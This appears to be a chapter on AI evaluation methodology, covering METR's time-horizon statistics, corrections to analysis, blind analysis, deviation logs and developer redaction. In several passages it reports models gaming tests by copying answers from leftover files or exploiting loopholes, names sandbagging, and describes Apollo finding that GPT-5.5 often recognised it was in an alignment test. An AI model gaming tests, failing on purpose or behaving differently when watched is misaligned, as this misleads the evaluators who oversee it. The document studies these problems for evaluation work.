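A model can still pass some faulty tasks if it happens to have learned what the tests require. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which does not appear in the instructions, so a programmer could fix the fault properly and still fail. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it recalled a detail from the software's later release notes.

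When a task may be faulty, the evaluator should ask whether a careful expert with only the written instructions could have passed it. If not, the evaluator should remove the task for every model, or repair it and run every model again. The models that passed did produce working code, but dropping the task only for the models that failed would give every model either a pass or an exemption. If some models passed by exploiting a loophole, the evaluator's rule on cheating applies to those runs.

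Technical failures need different treatment, because the task may be sound. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest problems in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48. Epoch was short of time and generally marked these attempts as incorrect. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. It would have scored 19% if it had also solved the eight affected by errors. Epoch published the number of errors, so readers can work out this range.

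For DeepSeek-V3.2, which also had frequent connection errors, Epoch drew a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers and retried each until it finished. The smaller sample made the score less precise, but the connection errors no longer counted against the model.

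## Changing the statistical analysis after the results are in

Evaluators can change a published result without changing any of the runs, because the result also depends on the statistical model used to analyze the scores. METR did this on 3 March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in the code that calculates time horizons. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on its chart, fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12 hours.

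### The penalty that flattened the curves

METR meant to choose each model's 50% time horizon h and slope b to make the observed marks as likely as possible. METR's code had instead been maximising

10 × L − b²

where L is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve explains the marks. The second term is a penalty that grows as the curve gets steeper. Statisticians often add penalties like this to stop a curve from chasing noise, but METR had no good reason to push its slopes towards zero.

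A flatter slope also moves the horizon. The formula for the curve can be rearranged to give

h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/b)

where p is the model's success rate on tasks of length t. Suppose the marks clearly show that a model passes two thirds of four-hour tasks, so that p/(1 − p) is 2. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is 12.7 hours. With a slope of 0.5, it is 16 hours. The 80% horizon moves the other way, from about 76 minutes to 60.

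Flattening the slope has the opposite effect on a weak model. If the model passes only a third of four-minute tasks, changing the slope from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers its 50% horizon from about 1.3 minutes to 1 minute. METR found that in its own results the penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Correcting this cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR left the penalty in the code but changed the 10 to 100,000, making the penalty negligible.

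### Why the best models are the most sensitive

When a model passes exactly half the tasks of some length, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the slope drops out of the formula. A model in the middle of the suite's range is close to this case. It has many tasks on both sides of its horizon, so its scores largely determine the estimate, whatever slope the evaluator uses.

Few tasks are longer than a leading model's time horizon, the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. METR's suite has none longer than 30 hours, so the evaluator has to extend the curve from shorter tasks, and the estimated horizon depends on the slope. If a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks, changing the slope from 0.6 to 0.5 moves its horizon from 40 hours to 64.

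Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and says it is this wide because the task suite is nearly saturated. METR calculates this interval, like its others, by assuming that the curve has the right shape and that the recorded task lengths are correct.

### Other ways to analyse Claude Opus 4.6

After the correction, METR's analyst looked for other choices that might matter as much, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was closest to the edge of the suite.

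The logistic curve was very sensitive to results on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a minute or two, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures are so unlikely under a steep curve that the fitted curve becomes flatter, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon. The analyst tested this by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

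The analyst then tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. One gave every model the same slope. Another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task would be less surprising. Others used differently shaped curves or averaged the results of tasks of similar length. Estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other models varied less.

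The choice of tasks mattered more. Using only private tasks lowered the estimate from about 12 hours to 7, almost entirely because it removed RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so excluding public tasks also excludes an entire type of work at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. It succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed. METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench, although a 40% drop could look like evidence that it had memorised the public tasks.

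METR also treats each task's length as exactly known, although the recorded lengths are rough. The analyst estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length. When nobody has finished a task and staff have to estimate its length, 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. These random errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest recorded lengths, because those tend to include tasks whose lengths came out too high by chance. This exaggerates the horizon of any model that passes them.

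METR's analyst tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. For the second correction, called SIMEX, the analyst added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose on average, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. This gave 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. That estimate is uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. The analyst could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

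Most of these changes lower the estimate for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't show the true figure is lower. ErnestScribbler later corrected for people who failed a task, a change METR had not tested, and the estimates rose. Whether the alternatives seem to raise or lower the estimate depends partly on which ones people have thought to try.

### What outside reanalyses found

Two outside reanalyses examined different parts of METR's method. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, asked whether METR had used the right curve. In November, ErnestScribbler kept METR's general approach and asked how much errors in the human times could affect the results.

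METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty rises steadily with length over most of the range but hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

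The new curve mainly changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these estimates moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly identical.

That agreement is compatible with METR's finding that the strongest model is the most sensitive to the choice of curve, because Nguyen and Fithian started from a version of METR's method with one slope for all models. METR's published estimates use a separate slope for each model, and switching to a shared slope makes a large difference for Opus 4.6. The October analysis shows that once an evaluator uses a shared slope, changing the curve's shape has little further effect on the estimates for the strongest models. The analysis also takes the human times as given.

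In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. But if the times were all too long or all too short, by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, was far more stable, partly because of arithmetic. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's doesn't change. The doubling time can change only if the factor varies with task length.

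ErnestScribbler identified one possible error of this kind but lacked the data to test it. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the recorded times for long tasks are too short. If the times are right for one-minute tasks and half what they should be for ten-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, a measured doubling time of 4.3 months would really be about 3.9 months. The error would have to be much larger to change anyone's view of the trend.

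The doubling time of 4.3 months comes from an earlier reanalysis, Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), which gave a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months and agreed closely with METR. But a single doubling time only makes sense if growth is exponential. Moss fitted four shapes of growth to the data, including one that speeds up and one that levels off, and all four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Under exponential growth, AI models would reach a horizon of 125 years of human work in mid-2032. Under one of the accelerating shapes, they would reach it at the end of 2029, and under the shape that levels off, they would almost never reach it.

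Estimates of the 80% horizon were much less stable. Moss asked how often a model would succeed on a randomly chosen task of a given length, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too high by roughly a factor of ten. For one leading model, Moss's estimate was about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model, with the same definition of the 80% horizon, had given results about twice as high as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. How to treat these errors matters most for the long tasks, because only about 5 of the 30 longest had times from people who had finished them. Both analysts were competent and had stated what they were estimating, but their results differed by about a factor of 20.

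### What justifies a change

The evidence an evaluator needs to justify changing its analysis after seeing the results depends on whether it is fixing an error, replacing a model that fits badly, or choosing between equally good methods.

**Fixing an error** requires showing that the code or the calculation is wrong. METR could explain why the penalty term didn't belong there and show how it affected every model's result. An evaluator can also simulate marks for an imaginary model with a known horizon and check whether the code recovers it. The evaluator should then correct every affected figure, whether it goes up or down.

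When METR measured how well each method predicted held-out results, the version with the penalty did about as well as the corrected one. Predictive accuracy alone would have given no reason to remove the penalty, so a better fit is not the right test for an error.

Staff can bias the result if they check their code only after a surprising horizon, just as they can when they look for cheating. An evaluator can register a fixed set of code checks and run them on every model, including those with unsurprising results.

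**Replacing a statistical model that fits badly** requires evidence from data that weren't used to fit the new one. A more flexible curve can always match the existing results more closely, so a closer match is weak evidence that the curve is better. METR left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted the curve to an AI model's other results, and used it to predict the missing ones. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because results on the other tasks in a family can make the missing result easy to predict.

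The shared slope had lower error than METR's usual method on both of METR's measures of prediction error. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 12 measures, and the shared slope did better on 11. Their own more flexible curves did better than the shared slope on all 12. This is good evidence for changing the method, particularly since it doesn't depend on choosing one favourable measure.

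The history of that flexible curve shows why a visible misfit isn't enough reason to change the analysis. In January 2026, before it had published any result for Opus 4.6, METR wrote that its two-parameter curve could not fit both ends of the data, and that an improvement on hard tasks could even lower a model's 80% horizon. METR thought a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, would be better, but it had kept the simpler curve partly because it was easy to understand. When METR's analyst tried a spline in March, it didn't predict better than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because METR fitted a separate spline for each model, while theirs succeeded by sharing one across all models. If METR had switched in January because the existing curve looked wrong, it might have adopted something worse.

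Prediction tests also have limits. They average over the whole suite, so a method can score best because it predicts ten-minute tasks better, which may have little to do with where a leading model's curve crosses 50%. One of Nguyen and Fithian's measures partly addresses this, because it depends only on the horizons a method estimates for success rates near 50%. It penalises failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. But no test can check a curve beyond the longest task, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks might not follow the same pattern.

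An evaluator can register the prediction test, including the measure and how large an improvement would justify switching methods. If it tries 11 curves and several measures without such a rule, one curve will probably come out ahead on some measure by chance. For the model that prompted the change, the evaluator should keep the registered analysis as the main result and report the new one beside it. The new method can become the main analysis for the next model.

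When two analyses are equally defensible, only convention supports choosing one over the other. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time increases, using a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves produced very similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. An evaluator could justify using either curve, but not switching between them after seeing which gave the longer horizon.

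Keeping the conventional method makes new figures comparable with old ones and stops evaluators from choosing whichever method they prefer, but they should still report the results of the alternatives. For example, the choice of whether to include public tasks changed the figure for Opus 4.6 by almost five hours.

### Reporting every defensible analysis

When several analyses are equally good, an evaluator can report all of them. Psychologists developed this approach, called multiverse analysis, for the problem of forking paths. The researcher lists each choice and its defensible options, runs every combination and shows the full range of results. A specification curve displays the results from lowest to highest and marks which options produced each one, so that readers can see which choices matter.

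METR's March analysis contains enough information for a small multiverse. For four of the curves, it gives the noise-adjusted horizon of Opus 4.6 and the percentage by which the adjustment changed it, both with and without the public tasks. Working backwards from those percentages gives 16 estimates of the 50% horizon, in hours:

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise-adjusted | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise-adjusted |
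|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes (METR's method) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| One slope for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

METR's published figure is the highest of the 16, and the median is about 7.1 hours. METR had chosen its method long before Opus 4.6 existed, so this isn't a sign that it picked the most impressive number. But a reader who sees only "12 hours" would not guess that every other combination in the table gives a lower figure.

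The choices in the table also interact. Switching to a shared slope lowers the estimate for all tasks by more than three hours without the noise adjustment, but slightly raises it with the adjustment. Testing one change at a time, as most robustness checks do, would have missed this interaction.

The 16 estimates should not be counted as votes, however. Half of them use only private tasks because that choice has two options. If the table included ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts, half the estimates might be 28 to 47% higher, and the median would rise. Because the results of a multiverse analysis depend on its list of choices, an evaluator should register the list before seeing the results. Vaccaro suggests also registering how the estimates will be combined, for instance by pooling them or by reporting the worst case, which for a test of dangerous abilities would be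 the longest horizon.

#### Anchoring in 2,430 versions

In Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring, described earlier, the models' scores on the anchoring index ranged from strongly negative to more than 1 across the 2,430 versions. The index is zero if the number a model has just seen has no effect on its estimate, and positive if the estimate moves towards that number. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

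Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from a much larger set, all from different families and all showing human-like anchoring, and present them as a check on each other. Readers would mistake this for a robust finding.

The simulation is a less useful guide to how much *analysis* matters. Of the six things Vaccaro varied, only the outlier rule is a choice about how to analyse data already collected. Models may really differ in how strongly they anchor, and a large anchor may have a different effect from a small one. Some of the spread therefore reflects facts about the models and would remain even if every researcher followed a perfect plan.

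Evaluators should likewise limit a multiverse analysis to different ways of estimating the same quantity. Horizons that count cheating as failure measure something different from horizons that count it as success, so putting both on one specification curve would make a disagreement about what to measure look like uncertainty in the estimate.

### Hiding the answer until the method is settled

To avoid choosing an analysis by its result, physicists often hide the final answer until they have agreed on the method. This is called blind analysis. A team searching for a new particle may hide the data where the particle would appear and develop its selection rules on the rest. A team measuring a constant may instead have its software add a secret number to the result.

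In the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures how particles called muons behave in a magnetic field, two people outside the team set the clock that timed the measurements to a frequency they kept secret. The team could study its data, look for faults and argue about corrections, but without the frequency it could not calculate the final value. In 2021, after the members had agreed that the analysis was finished, they revealed the frequency and published the resulting value.

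As in clinical trials, blinding lets the team respond to problems it finds in the real data. This would help evaluators because a new model may cause problems that older models didn't. For example, when METR's analyst added noise to the task lengths, one of the flexible methods sometimes gave a curve for Opus 4.6 that never crossed 50%. Staff could find such a fault and decide how to handle it without knowing the horizon.

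Replacing the models' names with letters before the analysts get the scores wouldn't hide the models' identities very well. The newest model usually passes the most long tasks, so an analyst could guess which letter it was. Even if the names stayed hidden, the analyst could see which methods gave the top model a longer time horizon.

Hiding the horizon itself would work better. The software could pick a different secret factor for each model, say between a quarter and four, and multiply the model's horizon, confidence interval and 80% horizon by it. This wouldn't affect how well the curve fits, so analysts could still compare prediction errors, look at the slope and see how wide the interval was relative to the estimate. They would have to work without the marks for individual tasks, because anyone who sees a model pass most of the ten-hour tasks can estimate its horizon without software.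 Someone else would check the marks and keep the factors secret.

Evaluators would also need a rule for changing the analysis after they reveal the result. Some mistakes become noticeable only when a number looks absurd, and it would be foolish for evaluators to publish a figure they know is wrong. Under a sensible rule, they would change the analysis only to correct a demonstrated error, and would publish the figures from before and after the correction.

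A small organisation may find all this too elaborate, because the people who analyse the results often also watched the runs. It can still get part of the benefit by deciding on each change, and writing down the decision and the reason for it, before calculating the change's effect. For example, staff could see that the penalty term was a mistake without knowing the new horizon of Opus 4.6.

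## Reporting changes, and reading what evaluators disclose

Even with a good plan, staff will change some rules during an evaluation. Readers can judge those changes only if the evaluator reports them in enough detail and nobody removes the details before publication.

### What to record about a change

The psychologists Willroth and Atherton (2024) designed a standard table for reporting deviations from a preregistered plan, because researchers, themselves included, had been scattering these reports through footnotes, appendices and separate files. Each deviation gets its own row, where researchers copy the plan's original wording, describe what they did instead, choose a type and a reason from menus, and explain how the change might affect a reader's interpretation.

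They also record when the change happened. The template has five stages: before data collection, during collection, after collection but before anyone has opened the data, after opening the data but before knowing the planned result, and after knowing that result. The risk of bias grows with each stage. AI evaluators need to be more precise, because staff often watch runs and see individual marks long before anyone calculates a score. An entry should therefore name who made the decision and list the results that person had seen. Where possible, it should also give the final result under both the old rule and the new one, as Willroth and Atherton recommend.

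The template has a separate part for "unregistered steps", which are choices the plan didn't cover. Willroth and Atherton give an example from their work on personality in rural and urban areas. Their plan sorted places into three levels of rurality but didn't specify whether to treat the levels as categories or points on a scale. The first author ran the analysis with the levels as a scale, and the team then realised it had meant to use categories. They reported the analysis with categories in the main text and noted that the scale gave the same pattern of significant results. An AI evaluator would face a similar gap if its plan counted cheating as failure but didn't cover failed attempts to cheat.

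*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) discusses five situations in which researchers may need to deviate: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violated assumptions, and a false background hypothesis that the test relies on. In an AI evaluation, examples might be, in the same order, a server failure, a mistyped token limit, a plan that doesn't mention refusals, scores that don't follow the expected curve, and hidden tests that turn out not to check what staff thought they did.

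Lakens would judge each change by its effect on the severity of the test (how likely the test was to expose a false claim) and on the validity of the inference. Dropping a task that nobody could complete leaves fewer tasks but makes the score a better measure of ability. Lowering a pass mark after a model has narrowly missed it makes the test less severe without making the inference more valid. Willroth and Atherton likewise advise keeping the planned analysis as the main one unless a change is necessary or clearly an improvement.

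Rubin (2025) objects to this defence of preregistration, arguing that a plan doesn't help readers judge a test's severity if researchers may deviate from it. A deviation entry can't fully answer this objection, because it records the change that staff made but not the changes they would have made if the score had been different. The most useful part of the entry is therefore the result under the original rule, which readers can use without trusting anyone's motives.

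Some researchers hide deviations because they expect to be punished for admitting them. Willroth and Atherton asked journal editors how deviations would affect their opinion of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average was 3.3 for deviations the authors had reported and 1.3 for deviations discovered during review. The sample included only 34 of the 170 editors they contacted, and those 34 may care more about openness than the rest. Still, institutions in psychology have begun to treat deviations as normal. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* encourages authors to use the table, and the Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* provides a form that researchers can complete and archive.

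### A completed entry

Suppose an evaluator is following the sample plan for a threshold test, in which a model makes four runs at each of 60 tasks. The plan covers three kinds of cheating. On day six, reviewers find that the model has sometimes copied answers from temporary files that the evaluator's own earlier tests had left on the machine, which is not one of the three. The evaluator could report the change like this:

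| Entry 4 of 7 | |
|---|---|
| **What the plan said** | A run may involve cheating if the model has "taken the answer from the test files, altered the test or broken a written rule". |
| **What we did** | We also counted copying an answer from any other file as cheating. We searched all 240 runs for it and changed 12 passes to failures. |
| **When, and who decided** | The methods lead decided on day six. The outside adviser read the reasons before anyone changed a mark. |
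| **Results already seen** | The methods lead had read a description of the behaviour but had seen no scores. Two reviewers knew that the affected runs had passed. Nobody had calculated the overall score. |
| **Why** | We had not known about the leftover files. A model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the task. |
| **Result under the plan's rule** | 72 of 240 runs passed (30%). The 95% interval is at most 18 to 42%. |
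| **Result under the new rule** | 60 of 240 runs passed (25%). The 95% interval is at most 14 to 36%. |
| **Effect on the conclusion** | None. The model is below the 50% threshold under both rules. |

The new rule lowered the score, which makes it less likely that the developer will have to add safeguards. A sceptical reader might wonder whether staff would have looked as hard for a mistake whose correction raised the score. The entry can't show whether they would have, but this matters little here because both rules lead to the same conclusion. If the conclusions had differed, the sample plan would have required the evaluator to report "undetermined".

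### What six evaluators disclose

The table below compares one recent report or set of results from each of six evaluators. "Not found" means only that the item didn't turn up, and the evaluator may have published it elsewhere. The entries for the UK AI Security Institute rely on OpenAI's description of the institute's test on simulated networks, so they may understate what the institute disclosed. For the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, a template for evaluation reports turned up but no completed report.

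| Evaluator and report | Dated plan | Scoring rules | Alternative scores | Change log | Data or transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not found | Yes, including a definition of cheating | Three treatments of cheating | Not found in the post | Two cheats described, transcripts not found |
| UK AI Security Institute, simulated networks | Not found | Not found | Results at different token budgets | Not found | Not found |
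| CAISI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | Not found | In part, such as how it marked connection errors | Old and corrected versions of the benchmark | Yes | Some problems public, transcripts not found |
| ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra | Standing policy, but no plan for this test found | Rules on runs, tools and cost | Two setups, each at six levels of effort | Not found | Cost of every run, transcripts not found |
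| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Standing methodology, but no dated plan found | Public methodology | Not found | Not found | Not found |

No plan with an independently confirmed date was found for any of the six. They may still decide their methods in advance. The UK institute writes internal plans, and METR was already counting cheating as failure before GPT-5.6 Sol existed. A standing public rule serves much of the same purpose as a registered plan if readers can see when the evaluator adopted it and whether it has changed since.

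Evaluators more often disclose alternative scores, which are probably more useful to a reader than a plan alone. A reader who saw only METR's plan for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have known that the treatment of cheating could change the estimate by a factor of more than 20. But varying the token budget or setup tests something different from varying the scoring rules, so a report can include many alternative scores of one kind and none of the other.

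METR documents its changes, but in separate posts. When it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it explained that most of the change in its estimates came from the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share from new testing software. It announced its March correction separately too. A reader who arrives at the GPT-5.6 Sol post from a news story would have to know that these other posts exist. A single dated list of changes, linked from every result, would let that reader find them.

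Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows what such a list can reveal, although it comes from a developer rather than an independent evaluator. In an entry dated 24 November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had replaced a chart of scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles because the original showed results on the public test set instead of a hidden one. It also corrected its earlier statement that it had trained the model only on the benchmark's public training tasks, when it had also used the public test tasks. If Anthropic had replaced the chart without listing the change, people who had read the first version would have had no reason to look again.

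### When the developer can change the text

A careful record of changes is less useful if the company whose model is being tested can alter it. METR's recent reports involve three powers: to approve a text, edit it, and remove material from it.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR says the approval requirement changed none of its conclusions. It also says the two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR can freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that is now public. This is reassuring, but an informal understanding is weaker than OpenAI's legal right to block publication.

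This arrangement was once an exception. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR noted that no other report on its website had needed a company's approval. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed in a forum comment what the review had removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Readers can tell from this list that the cuts were probably minor, but there is no such list for the post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

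METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared in Anthropic's system card, carries a note that METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The same note appears on the summaries for Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) published three weeks earlier, and for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR's sign-off means that it was willing to stand behind the final wording, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a typo or softened a sentence that METR then accepted.

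Much of the evidence came from Anthropic too. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied primarily on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, together with background information on earlier models and trends. It supplemented this with its own tests, for which it had ten business days of access. METR states this plainly, and readers should give it at least as much weight as the note about editing, because a developer that supplies most of the evidence can influence a conclusion without changing the text.

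METR (2026) published its Mythos 5.2 summary on 9 November but labelled the contents as observations from 23 September. In the meantime, METR had finished a separate assessment of Anthropic using far more internal information, and it directed readers there for its broader view. METR could easily have revised the September observations to agree with what it had learned since. The date lets readers see what METR believed on the earlier evidence, and other evaluators could usefully date their observations in the same way.

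#### The redacted assessment

That separate assessment concerned how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

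Publishing that range was good practice, because a reader who saw only "twice as fast" would not know that one of METR's analyses found hardly any acceleration. But readers can't judge which analysis is best supported, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Its stated aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it the kind of evidence outsiders would most want to examine themselves.

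METR used its right to disclose redactions to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also says it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know roughly where information is missing, though METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of review leaves room for disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day under the same redaction rights, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic presumably didn't welcome that statement, but it stayed in the published review. One such case doesn't show what would happen if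 METR reached a much more damaging conclusion.

METR was most open about a revised text in May 2026, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that the company was expected to update. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can check for themselves what changed. Each review has an appendix explaining the review process and the differences between the two versions.

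#### What a log is worth if someone else can cut it

A deviation log is valuable mainly because it is complete. If a developer can remove entries without leaving a trace, a log with no worrying entries could mean that nothing worrying happened or that the developer deleted the record of it.

Selective cuts can also make an honest evaluator look biased. Suppose an evaluator made ten changes to the scoring of a test for dangerous abilities. Five raised the model's score and five lowered it by similar amounts. If the developer removes four of the changes that lowered the score from the published log, readers will see five changes that raised the score and only one that lowered it. They will suspect that the evaluator was trying to make the model look dangerous, and will discount a sound result.

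Evaluators can guard against this if, before testing, they agree with the developer on what it may cut. The number of entries, their dates, who made each decision and the score under each rule rarely contain trade secrets, so the evaluator can insist on publishing them. The developer may have good reason to remove descriptions of its model's behavior or how its software works. If entries are numbered, as in "4 of 7" above, readers can see when one is missing, and an evaluator with a right like the one METR has with Anthropic can say why.

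The evaluator can also publish a hash of the full log before sending it to the developer. An auditor who later gets permission to read the original can then confirm that nobody has changed it. The hash doesn't help the public directly, but a developer is less likely to ask for an unjustified cut if a regulator may later compare the published log with the original. If the developer refuses all of these terms, the evaluator should state at the top of its report that the list of changes may be incomplete.

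### What reporting guidance asks for

ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, represents Canada in the international network of AI institutes. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out a minimum for any evaluation report. Evaluators should explain the test's purpose, how they carried it out, exactly which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the results are, and their relationship with the developer. The paper says they should be as open as possible by default but withhold dangerous material, attack methods, and test questions that developers could use for training.

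ISED also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive details, and developers may need the full findings to fix their models. Evaluators could apply this to a deviation log by publishing a short version and giving the complete one to a trusted body. That would be better than showing the complete log only to the developer.

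OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 concentrates on whether the evidence supports the claim. It asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring what a model can do at its best, comparing models, or testing safeguards. They should then describe the tasks, the system they tested, the budget and the elicitation. Finally, they should report how they checked for five problems:

- cheating;
- refusals that hide what the model can do;
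- test material in the training data or within reach during the test;
- broken tasks;
- sandbagging, which means failing on purpose.

OpenAI wants reports to show how confirmed cases affected the scoring. When an evaluator disqualifies some successes, it should tell readers which ones, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. METR largely did this a month later, when it published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

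The playbook also has a good example of a report whose scores would have been accurate but much too reassuring on their own. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release, then checked whether it would fail on purpose. The model answered correctly, but Apollo also read its reasoning. In 52% of samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised it was in an alignment test, compared with none in a comparison condition.

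Independent evaluators test OpenAI, so it has an interest in what they disclose, and its list has no item for the developer's right to approve or edit the report. ISED, by contrast, asks evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Neither asks for a dated plan or a list of deviations from it. OpenAI does want evaluators to explain changes in their test setup between evaluations, but a change made partway through a single evaluation could go unreported under both sets of guidance.

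In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and built a system that gathers published results into a standard record. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, developers gave none of these settings and outside parties gave 16.6%.

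Some of these gaps may come from the databases that feed the system, because an evaluator could have described a setting in a paper without anyone entering it in a database. Missing entries less easily explain the lack of duplicate results. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually have no second score for comparison. When more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

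The underlying framework includes preregistration, pilot runs and changes made during testing, but the cards mostly omit them. Reuel and colleagues limited the cards to information likely to appear in published documents, because people rarely fill in forms that demand new work, and left the rest to linked systems such as preregistration archives. An evaluator could therefore complete every field on a card without revealing that it had changed its scoring rule after seeing the results.

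### Checking a report against its plan

A plan and a log of deviations are of little use if nobody compares them with the report, and comparing them is slow. In a 2013 survey of reviewers for medical journals, only about a third had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey and presents a free tool that uses language models to do part of the comparison. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* found that undisclosed deviations were frequent in 300 studies and that plans often lacked detail, a problem the tool could help with.

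A user gives RegCheck a plan and a paper and chooses the points to compare, such as sample size or exclusions. The software splits both documents into short overlapping passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each point, it finds the passages in both documents closest in meaning to the user's description of that point, with a keyword search as a backup. A language model reads those passages and returns a verdict of "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence". Every verdict links to word-for-word quotations, so the user can check it in seconds.

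Cummins and colleagues give several reasons not to ask an ordinary chatbot to compare the two documents, though that would be simpler. Its answers can vary with trivial details of the prompt. In one study they cite, adding or removing a colon changed a model's accuracy on a sorting task by as much as 76 percentage points. If a chatbot judges all the points in one answer, a mistake about the first may also affect the rest, so RegCheck judges each point separately by default.

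Cummins and colleagues illustrate RegCheck with an invented diabetes trial and 11 points of comparison. Five match and three can't be checked. The other three are deviations: the trial enrolled 212 patients instead of 300, it excluded people with a kidney-function score below 45 instead of 30, and it replaced the average change in blood sugar with the share of patients who reached a target. A tired reviewer could easily miss the change from 30 to 45. The example shows what a RegCheck report looks like, but not how often its verdicts are right. Cummins and colleagues were still testing that in July 2026.

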